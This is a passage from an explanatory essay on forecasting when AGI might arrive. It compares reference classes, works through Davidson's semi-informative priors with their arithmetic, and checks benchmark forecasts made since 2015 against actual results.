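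Other sceptics compare AI with technologies that people have promised for generations and never delivered, such as fusion power and the flying car. The title of Dreyfus's report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar comparison. Alchemists had some real successes, such as extracting mercury from what looked like dirt, and Dreyfus thought these had encouraged them to keep trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. He suspected that early AI programs were encouraging AI researchers in the same way.

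The comparison with alchemy is a fair warning against reading too much into early success. But "long-promised technologies that never arrived" is useless as a reference class, because its definition includes the outcome. A technology leaves the class when it arrives, as flight did in 1903, so the success rate is always zero. Even the alchemists' goal turned out to be physically possible. In the twentieth century, physicists made tiny amounts of gold by changing the nuclei of other metals, though at enormous expense.

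A third group of sceptics compares talk of AGI with prophecies of doom or paradise. Palladium, for example, suspects a recurring social pattern. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since 2023, in familiar terms, and that utopian hype matches the panic. Sinha worries mainly that such language misdirects the public and lawmakers, which could be true whether AGI is near or far.

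People who use prophecies as a reference class usually conclude that the chance of anything extraordinary is close to zero. Failed prophecies of human extinction are worthless as evidence, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The failure of promised utopias is better evidence, but most of those prophets relied on scripture or a theory of history. AI forecasters make similar predictions and can be just as carried away, but some of their reasons concern machines that other people can test.

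### Goals that scientists set themselves

A reference class can include both successes and failures if it is defined by how projects began. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several reference classes in a 2021 report on when AGI might arrive. One consisted of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Nuclear power, fusion power and a large quantum computer would all belong to it. This class suggests that AGI has a fair chance of arriving over several decades, but it doesn't support any particular year.

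Feasible goals that scientific fields have set themselves are a better reference class than broken promises, but they are hard to list. Nobody keeps a complete record of these goals. Historians write more about the ones that succeeded, and researchers often abandon the others without announcing it. Forecasters also decide part of the question in advance when they judge what counts as "feasible". Someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery nobody has yet imagined would exclude it from the class, while someone who thinks it mostly needs more computers would call it easier than the typical member. Matching humans at every kind of mental work may also be a far larger goal than any other in the class.

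A forecaster can instead assume that AI is one of the technologies that follow a measured trend, and extend AI's own curve. People who expect AGI soon often argue this way, for example from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. But they first have to choose which curve to extend. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson reported that he had been asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take another two to four centuries.

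METR's curve is better evidence about recent progress than Hanson's figures, because METR measures what models do, while Hanson's figures were impressions from a few conversations. But trends are best at predicting whatever has been measured. METR's curve mostly covers software tasks, and nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI. Moravec had the same problem when he projected computing power. Computers kept getting faster much as he expected, but he couldn't know how much speed a mind required.

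### Farming, factories and electricity

Hanson has also made a much broader comparison, with the history of the world economy. In a 2000 paper, he described that history as a series of long periods of steady growth. Output doubled very slowly among hunter-gatherers, about a hundred times as fast in farming societies, and about a hundred times as fast again in industrial societies. Hanson saw the pattern as weak evidence that another mode of growth could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. He has named machine intelligence as the most likely cause.

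Past transitions in economic growth are almost the only reference class in which a change as large as AGI might bring would not be unusual, so the class appeals to people who expect such a change. But it contains only two transitions, to farming and to industry, and figures for the economy thousands of years ago are largely guesswork. Nobody set out to invent farming or the industrial revolution by a deadline, so the class is little help in judging whether a research programme will reach its goal. It can show that enormous changes in the pace of growth have happened, which is evidence against claims that they are impossible.

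In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new technology has to pass through several stages, each with limits on its speed.

People first invent a method and then use it in products. Early adopters take up the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. Slides by Narayanan give large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals making simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The standard historical case is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and methods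 of work around electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cited figures on AI use in 2024. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5% of their working hours. Those figures are old now, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it.

In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. People who cite their work as a reason to think that AGI is far away, as sometimes happens, are therefore misreading it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. The history of electricity can help someone estimate how long hospitals will take to reorganize around AI, but not when a machine will match a person at every cognitive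 task.

Disappointments and breakthroughs can't test a view that is consistent with both, so Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring how AI performs and spreads in practice. In September 2026 Narayanan offered software as an early result. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan grants that this precedent guarantees nothing, but by default he expects the same pattern in other work, including AI research. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk from Lee Vinsel's newsletter *How to Think About Technology*, likewise describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

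Both observations come from the first few years of a process that is supposed to last decades, so they fit the start of a faster transformation as well as a slow one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

A better objection is that electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, whereas AI may be able to do much of the work of fitting itself into a company. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although everyone can see the drawbacks. That answer is convincing for regulated industries and for anything that requires a change in the law, but less so for a company that can reorganize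 itself without asking anyone. Narayanan himself says that the balance between human and machine control could break if AI improves itself in a closed loop with no people involved, though he doubts that even this would necessarily lead to superintelligence. The comparison with electricity is therefore most useful while people have to take part in each stage.

### Reference class tennis

With so many classes available, an argument about AI can go on indefinitely. One person compares AI to fusion and the other compares it to flight, then the first brings up perpetual motion and the second brings up the nuclear chain reaction. Each picks the class that favours their own side, and neither learns anything about AI. People who argue about AI online call this *reference class tennis*.

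Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, thought the term "outside view" was making such arguments worse. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with someone's claim that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff must rely on the outside view, because nobody has seen one happen. Kokotajlo replies that this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if people had seen many takeoffs.

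He lists methods that people have described to him as the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He complains that studies showing the benefits of reference classes make all the other methods seem more credible, even though those studies never tested them. He proposes that people drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using.

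Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued with Hanson about these questions since 2008, supported Kokotajlo's proposal but expected people to evade it. They would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting", pick a class that gave the answer they wanted, and put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. He pointed out that in the experiments where the outside view did well, the new case was of the same kind as the past ones, as when people predict how late they will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished it in other years. He suggested that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy.

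The curriculum team passes this test easily. AGI probably fails it for every class above except perhaps the goals of scientific fields, and it would pass there only because the members of that class are so unlike one another. This limits the test's usefulness, since a case can pass just because the class is so varied.

Another reader objected that even the Christmas example involves a choice. A shopper could use the last ten years, every year since becoming an adult, or every year of their life, and has to judge that this year belongs with the others. The reader seems right that AI is a far harder case than Christmas shopping, but not a different kind of case.

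Yudkowsky had earlier objected that a resemblance is worthless unless the same causes lie behind it. In 2008 he gave the example of people who expected neural networks to be intelligent because brains are intelligent and made of neurons. The example looks weaker now that nearly all the leading AI systems are neural networks. But his principle still holds, since networks that resembled brains about as much did little of interest for decades, until engineers gave them far more data and computing power.

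Some of Kokotajlo's readers defended the term "outside view". One reviewer said that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone proposing to abolish those words. Another kept using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that the label had made Hanson's argument from farming and industry sound stronger than it was.

The most substantial reply came from a reader who pointed to forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for events such as elections and coups. Tournament forecasters also have many reference classes to choose from and no clear principle for choosing, but this evidently doesn't ruin the method. In 2016 Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training had made tournament forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate. The training taught them to look for comparison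 classes, along with several other techniques, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from base rates. The reader claimed only that tournaments provide a little evidence that forecasters can manage the choice, and granted that it might be much harder for other questions. It is surely much harder for AGI, because most tournament questions are about events with plenty of precedents, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

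The same reader gave an example of a narrow class that does help with AI. In the years before 2021, some people argued that AI programs had become about as intelligent as insects just as computers had become about as powerful as insect brains. They concluded that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the human brain. But decades earlier, Moravec had claimed in his book *Mind Children* that both milestones had recently been reached, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated them to the 1970s. If capable people have had the same impression about programs from such different periods, the impression is a poor way to measure progress. This removes one reason for thinking that AI is near, though it doesn't show that AI is far off.

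### How to choose a class

The insect example works because the cases in it share a specific step of reasoning, and because the reader was checking an argument rather than trying to predict a date. Someone who wants to predict a date needs some safeguard against choosing the reference class that gives the answer they already favour.

The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose the reference class before looking at the outcomes. Kahneman did this when he asked Fox to think of similar teams before asking how they had fared. This is harder with technology, since everyone knows what happened to flight and fusion. But a forecaster can still write down a criterion and include every case that meets it, or draw cases at random from an existing list, as Mizrahi did with past scientific theories.

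The reference class should be defined by how projects began, so that it includes failures as well as successes. "Goals that had a dedicated government laboratory before 1980" would work, but "great inventions" and "famous disappointments" would not, because they select projects by outcome. Someone then has to search for the projects that ended quietly, which takes far more work than recalling famous successes.

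Causes matter when choosing a reference class. The lungs of Venn's patient were a better guide than his birthplace because they had more influence on what would happen to him. In AI, a researcher can often test an idea within days and copy a working program at almost no cost, while fusion researchers may wait decades for a new reactor. This is a reason to give other computer technologies more weight than fusion when estimating how fast AI will progress. But nobody knows everything that AGI still requires, so AI also resembles machine translation in 1954, when researchers had a working demonstration but didn't know how much knowledge was missing. Judging these similarities requires studying AI itself, so even a careful outside view needs some of the inside view.

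Reasonable people will still pick different classes, so a forecaster should report several and say which outcome each one is about. Past AI forecasts help us judge how far to trust a date, the goals of scientific fields help us judge whether and when researchers will succeed, and electricity helps us judge how quickly a success will change the economy. If two classes lead to very different forecasts of the same outcome, the forecaster should show both, because an average would hide how much the forecast depends on the choice of class. It would also help to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as one of Kokotajlo's critics suggested.

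## How can a reference class be turned into a probability?

To get a forecast from a reference class, we need a way to turn the history of the class into a yearly chance of success, and a way to lower that chance as failures add up. Without these, forecasters who agree to compare AGI with other ambitious technologies, and accept that these often take most of a century, still might not know what chance to give AGI over the next ten years when researchers have already tried for seventy.

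Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, worked out a method for doing both. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only two things about AI each year: how much effort was going into it, and whether AGI had arrived. This hermit knows the history of other technologies but doesn't know what AI programs can do. Davidson asked what probability the hermit, on coming out in 2021, should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human.

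### Laplace's rule

The obvious method, dividing successes by attempts, gives every invention a zero chance of success until it first works. AI researchers had no successes at building AGI in 64 years, so this method puts the chance of AGI at zero in 2021 and in every later year.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this and illustrated it with the sunrise. An observer who knows nothing else about the universe has seen the sun rise on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that the observer at first considers every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is the fraction of successes the observer would get by adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, to the N real ones.

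For AGI, each calendar year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as an attempt. By the end of 2020, there had been 64 failures. Adding the imaginary success and failure makes one success in 66 attempts, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, or 1.5%. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1/67. The chance that AGI arrives at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is about 20%.

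That number isn't outlandish, but it comes from an absurd starting point. Before any real failures, one of the two observations is a success, so in 1956 the chance of AGI is 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Even Simon allowed ten years just for a computer to become chess champion. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the time, even if the facts about AI stay the same. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

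Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far. But people know before they start that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. If the initial estimate is far too high, the estimate after 64 failures will still be too high. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. By Laplace's reasoning, it will probably last about another month, but anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last much longer.

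### Four choices instead of one rule

Davidson kept Laplace's arithmetic but replaced the built-in assumptions with four choices that a forecaster has to make.

The most important input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success one would have assigned to the first year of effort before seeing any failures. Laplace's figure is 1/2. Davidson writes it as 1/X and prefers values of X between 100 and 1,000.

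The next choice is the number of *virtual successes*, imaginary successes like the one in Laplace's rule. This number controls how fast real failures lower the estimate. After n failures, with v virtual successes, the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose X is 100 and researchers fail for fifty years. With a tenth of a virtual success, the yearly chance falls from 1/100 to 1/600. Davidson thought this change far too big, since fifty failures in a row are not very surprising when each attempt has a 1% chance. With ten virtual successes, the chance falls only to 1/105, which would make sense only if the forecaster had known in advance almost exactly how hard AGI was. He preferred one virtual success, which gives 1/150, though he also took half of one seriously.

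One virtual success also makes the mathematics simple. The chance of failure in the next year is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). When we multiply these chances over m years, each denominator cancels with the numerator that follows it, and the chance of at least one success is:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2, and the formula gives 16/81, the 20% found above. If X is 100, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/179, or 8.9%. If X is 300, it is 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula gives an even chance of success within the first X − 1 years, so someone who chose 300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255.

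A forecaster must also choose a start date, because only failures after that date count. Davidson mostly used 1956. If X is 300, moving the start to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%. A forecaster could instead start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then, which cuts the result to 0.2%. But this counts a year of Stone Age farming the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern ones, and the result rose to 3.1%.

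The remaining choice is what to count as an attempt, or *trial*. A calendar year is the simplest option, but it ignores how much work people did that year.

### Finding X in the history of other projects

To get X from a reference class, a forecaster needs to know only the share q of its projects that succeed within m years. Rearranging the formula for a project with no failures yet gives X = m(1 − q)/q + 1. If a quarter of similar projects succeed within a century, X is about 300. If half succeed within fifty years, X is about 50.

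The arithmetic is easy, but finding q is hard. Davidson drew first-trial probabilities from four classes, and said how much he thought each could teach us about AGI:

| Reference class | First-trial probability, per year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
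| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He listed eleven ambitious technologies that had succeeded, taking a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so for his cautious estimate he assumed only a 25% chance of success within a century. That correction is sensible, but its size is a guess, so the estimate from the class he trusted most rests largely on his judgment.

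Davidson used the technologies of 2020 to check that the method doesn't give probabilities that are too high. Many fields are trying to build something transformative, and if each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect more revolutions per decade than anyone has ever seen. The limit from transformative developments works similarly. AGI would be one such development, so it can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than such developments in general, and Davidson assumed that history contained only two.

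The mathematical class has the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. AI Impacts updated the list in 2020. The share of conjectures still open follows a smooth curve, halving every 117 years. This is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 170 that an open conjecture will be resolved in any given year, however long it has been open.

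Wikipedia's conjectures are not a random sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high. But some conjectures are famous because they are hard, which would make the rate look too low. Davidson's more basic worry was that proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the four classes. His best single guess was 1/300, and he warned that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more. For calendar years, the range implies a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

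### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, and they had far better computers. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

One way Davidson defined a trial was as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he had no rough idea how much work AGI would take, and thought that each doubling of the total effort might matter about equally, whatever the starting total. Published AI papers, his stand-in for researchers, had grown by about 11% a year, while the number of researchers in the United States as a whole had grown by 4.3%. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counted as about two and a half ordinary years. That turns 64 years of past failure into 160, and the next sixteen years into 40. If X is 300, the formula then gives 40/499, or 8%, about the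 same as Davidson's more exact calculation. The extra failures lower the result, but the extra future attempts raise it by more.

The other definition is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. In 2020 the largest was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which used about $4.6 million worth of computing. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036. He considered two figures for spending on the largest training run by then, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. He reached his result of 15% by averaging several ways of setting the first-trial probability, some of which relied on estimates of the computation in a person's first thirty years of life or in all of animal evolution.

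Companies passed Davidson's conservative figure more than a decade early. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, which is as much as Davidson's central calculation allowed for 2036. These figures may include more than the final training run, but they leave little doubt that spending grew faster than Davidson expected.

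This doesn't necessarily mean that his probabilities for AGI are too low. A $1 billion run costs over 200 times as much as GPT-3's. Even if computing had not become cheaper after 2020, that increase would use up about 70% of the trials that the conservative scenario spread over sixteen years. None of those trials produced AGI, so they now count as failures. The chance of success by 2036 depends on how much further companies can afford to increase their spending, which has to be forecast separately.

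Davidson's results for the three definitions were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research work in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He initially gave the three definitions equal weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. His final estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. His estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

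### How much 64 failures count

By the formula, decades without AGI are weaker evidence against its arriving soon than people who argue from failed forecasts usually assume. If X is 300, someone unaware of the failures would put the chance of success in a sixteen-year period at 16/315, or 5.1%. After 64 years of failure the chance is 4.2%, so the whole record has lowered it by less than one percentage point. If X is 100, the record lowers the chance from 14% to 8.9%. It makes a drastic difference only to someone who began with Laplace's even chance of success in the first year, whose estimate falls from 94% to 20%.

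Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't arrive by 2036. The failures are strong evidence against the view that it would take only a few years, but they should barely change the estimate of someone who always thought it would take a long time. They can't by themselves justify an estimate for 2036 well below 5%. A forecaster who goes that low must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence about AI itself.

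The same is true of the suspicion that AGI is impossible. Suppose the hermit began with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. If it is impossible, 64 years without AGI are certain. If AGI is possible and X is 100, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 99/163, or 61%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6, and the hermit's probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 29% by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 6.3%.

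Optimists should change their minds far more. If X is 10, meaning a 10% chance in the first year, the same 20% probability that AI is impossible rises to 67%. Davidson found such a large change implausible and took it as a reason to reject very high first-trial probabilities.

A forecaster who can't decide on X can give weights to several values and update those weights as failures accumulate. Someone who gave equal weight to values of 10, 100 and 1,000 in 1956 should have updated the weights to 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. The updated weights give a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. The record of failure therefore helps a forecaster choose between first-trial probabilities, but 64 years of it isn't enough to distinguish 1/100 from 1/1,000 with any confidence.

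### Six years later

Davidson worked out in advance how his estimate would change if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The simpler formula for calendar years is easy to rerun for the end of 2026, though he did not publish the figures that follow. There have now been 70 failures, and ten years remain until the end of 2036:

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
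|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 16/379 = 4.2% | 10/379 = 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 = 8.9% | 10/179 = 5.6% |

The denominators are the same in both columns because six years have moved from the future to the past. The chance has fallen because ten years contain fewer opportunities than sixteen.

Between those two dates AI went from GPT-3, which could write a plausible paragraph but often drifted off topic, to systems that write most of the code at the companies that make them. The hermit has heard nothing about this. The formula gives six years of rapid progress the same weight as six years without any. Someone who had watched the progress would have had good reason to raise the estimate, but the method does not allow for this.

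Davidson knew about this weakness, but in 2021 he expected it to make the near-term figures too high. AI systems were then clearly far from AGI, so someone who could see them had reason to think AGI even less likely in the next few years than the hermit did. A forecaster might start from the 2.6% before looking at AI, but it is far below what informed people now estimate after looking. The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in 2026 gave AGI, on a demanding definition, roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the formula gives 3.4% for the same date if X is 300.

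### What critics object to

The answer depends heavily on the first-trial probability. A value of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. Davidson agrees that the choice is highly subjective, and he published a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers. Reviewers suggested different reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and making cheap gold from lead. He replies that values outside the range from 1/3,000 to 1/50 are hard to justify. This is a modest defence, because the answers at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of more than twenty. But the method does help two people who disagree identify which assumption they disagree about.

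Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report before it was published, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers have to search for them. Even careful readers can make mistakes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear explanation of the method, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His guess was 1/300, or 0.33%, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as the first-trial probability in the formula would raise that chance to 15%.

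Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If they choose a low first-trial probability because they know AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century, and then lower it again for the 64 failures, the result will be too low. Davidson tells forecasters to set their starting values as if they had not seen the failures. But they cannot forget what they know, and he has conceded that hindsight may have made his own range too conservative. Forecasters can also make the result too high by counting the growth of AI research twice. This happens if they already had fast-growing fields in mind when choosing X and then use researchers as trials. Davidson says he tried to avoid this, and advises anyone who has done it to give more weight to calendar years.

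A deeper objection is that AI research isn't a series of yearly trials with a fixed chance of AGI. Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI could not have arrived in 1957 because too many steps were missing. Davidson accepts this and offers models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He keeps the chance of success within the first century at 25%, as in his central case. With two required achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. The chance rises because these models make success in the early decades nearly impossible, so more of the 25% falls in later ones.

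This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. For all the hermit knows, there may be just one. Suppose somebody could show that three unrelated problems remained in 2020, each unsolved after 64 years of effort. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each would have a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance of solving all three would be 0.8%. Problems in AI are rarely so unrelated, since one advance, such as training larger networks on more data, has often helped with many of them. Still, a little knowledge of the field can change the estimate a lot, in this case by lowering it.

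Davidson also argues that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a curve that spreads the probability of success over possible amounts of effort. He expects that other reasonable curves based on the same views about difficulty would change his answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive. His expectation seems roughly right for someone who knows as little as the hermit, since the choice of X changes the answer far more than the shape of the curve does.

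Some readers worry that the method would give a sizable probability to anything, including the philosopher's stone. He answers that a forecaster should choose different inputs for such goals. Alchemists started much earlier than AI researchers, no serious scientific field is now looking for the stone, and there is more reason to think it impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence is possible. These are good reasons to treat the two goals differently, but they come from judgments about chemistry, brains and the state of research, which the formula only converts into a percentage.

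One academic reviewer objected to expressing such deep uncertainty as a single number. We would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about, but we should be much more willing to change our estimate for the unknown coin. The reviewer wanted a set of weighted probabilities and a way of making decisions that accounts for low confidence. Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest version and that the alternative deserved further work. For planning, his range of 1% to 18% is probably more useful than his central estimate of 8%.

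### When the rate itself changes

A past base rate is a good guide only while the process that produced it continues. The mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considered the least informative of his four reference classes, have since become an example of this.

The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can reverse the effect of another, dates from 1939. If half of all notable conjectures stay open for 117 years, about 60% should stay open for 87, so it was not unusual that this one was still open at the start of 2026. At that historical rate, it had a 0.6% chance of being resolved that year and about a 6% chance over the next ten. In July an AI model resolved it, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the result had been verified by the next morning.

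One result doesn't refute a rate of 1 in 170. With enough open conjectures, mathematicians should expect a famous one to be settled now and then, and people notice the one that was. But the Jacobian result came during a remarkable year for AI in mathematics. In spring, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described a test called First Proof, in which AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved over half of a set of research problems. On August 1, less than two weeks after the Jacobian result, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems himself, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

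AI Impacts counted correctly, but its rate summarised a long period in which people did nearly all the mathematical reasoning, and that period was over by 2026. Forecasters could not have predicted the change from the ages of conjectures alone, but those who also followed what AI models could do had months of warning before the Jacobian result. Nobody yet knows the new rate, because a few months of results are too few to measure it. AI may also be solving the problems that suit it best first, in which case progress could slow down later.

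The median of 75 years for ambitious technologies also comes from projects in which people did the research. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so that figure may overstate how long AGI will take. But past rates could be badly out of date for mathematics and only somewhat out of date for AGI, because a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it in the right form, while AI researchers often have to train a large model before they know whether an idea works.

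## How have forecasts about AI turned out since 2015?

Since about 2015, researchers have collected hundreds of forecasts about smaller steps than AGI, such as the score a program will reach on a particular test by a particular day. Many of them included probabilities, and many were for dates that have now passed. Unlike forecasts of AGI by 2050, these can already be checked. We can use them to see how well people have judged the recent pace of AI, and whether they still expect too much too soon, as Simon and Good did.

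### Mathematics came early

In 2021 a group at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt released MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best program solved 6.9% of them, and at least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score in each of the next four years on Hypermind, a platform where experienced forecasters compete for prize money. Their predictions struck him as surprisingly bold, but they were far too low:

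| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, already reached by the end of 2024 |

The last score settled the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which Barnett (2021) had posted on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public.

The first of these misses depended on luck. Google published the result of 50.3%, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their forecast for 2023 would have been too low even without such a coincidence. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They had expected a best score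 of 57.1% by June 2022, and the actual best was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand pictures altered to fool them.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts that he and others had made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. The true results fell near the middle of his range for both MATH and MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

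The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four of them were about what AI systems could do, and both groups thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

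| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because they missed the Minerva result, which came out while they were working.

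Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts. It probably beat predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

The "no change" rule did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, that did not happen, so its success does not show that it is a good way to forecast AI. A forecaster who always predicts that rare events will not happen will usually be right, but will miss advances such as an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal. The superforecasters may have done worst on AI because they had earned their reputation on questions about world politics, where predicting the status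 quo is usually right.

The same people were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups' median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were 32 and 60 times the amount captured. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general distrust of new technology. A single laboratory can set a benchmark record, but making hydrogen cheap takes factories, customers and usually subsidies.

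### Driverless cars and radiologists

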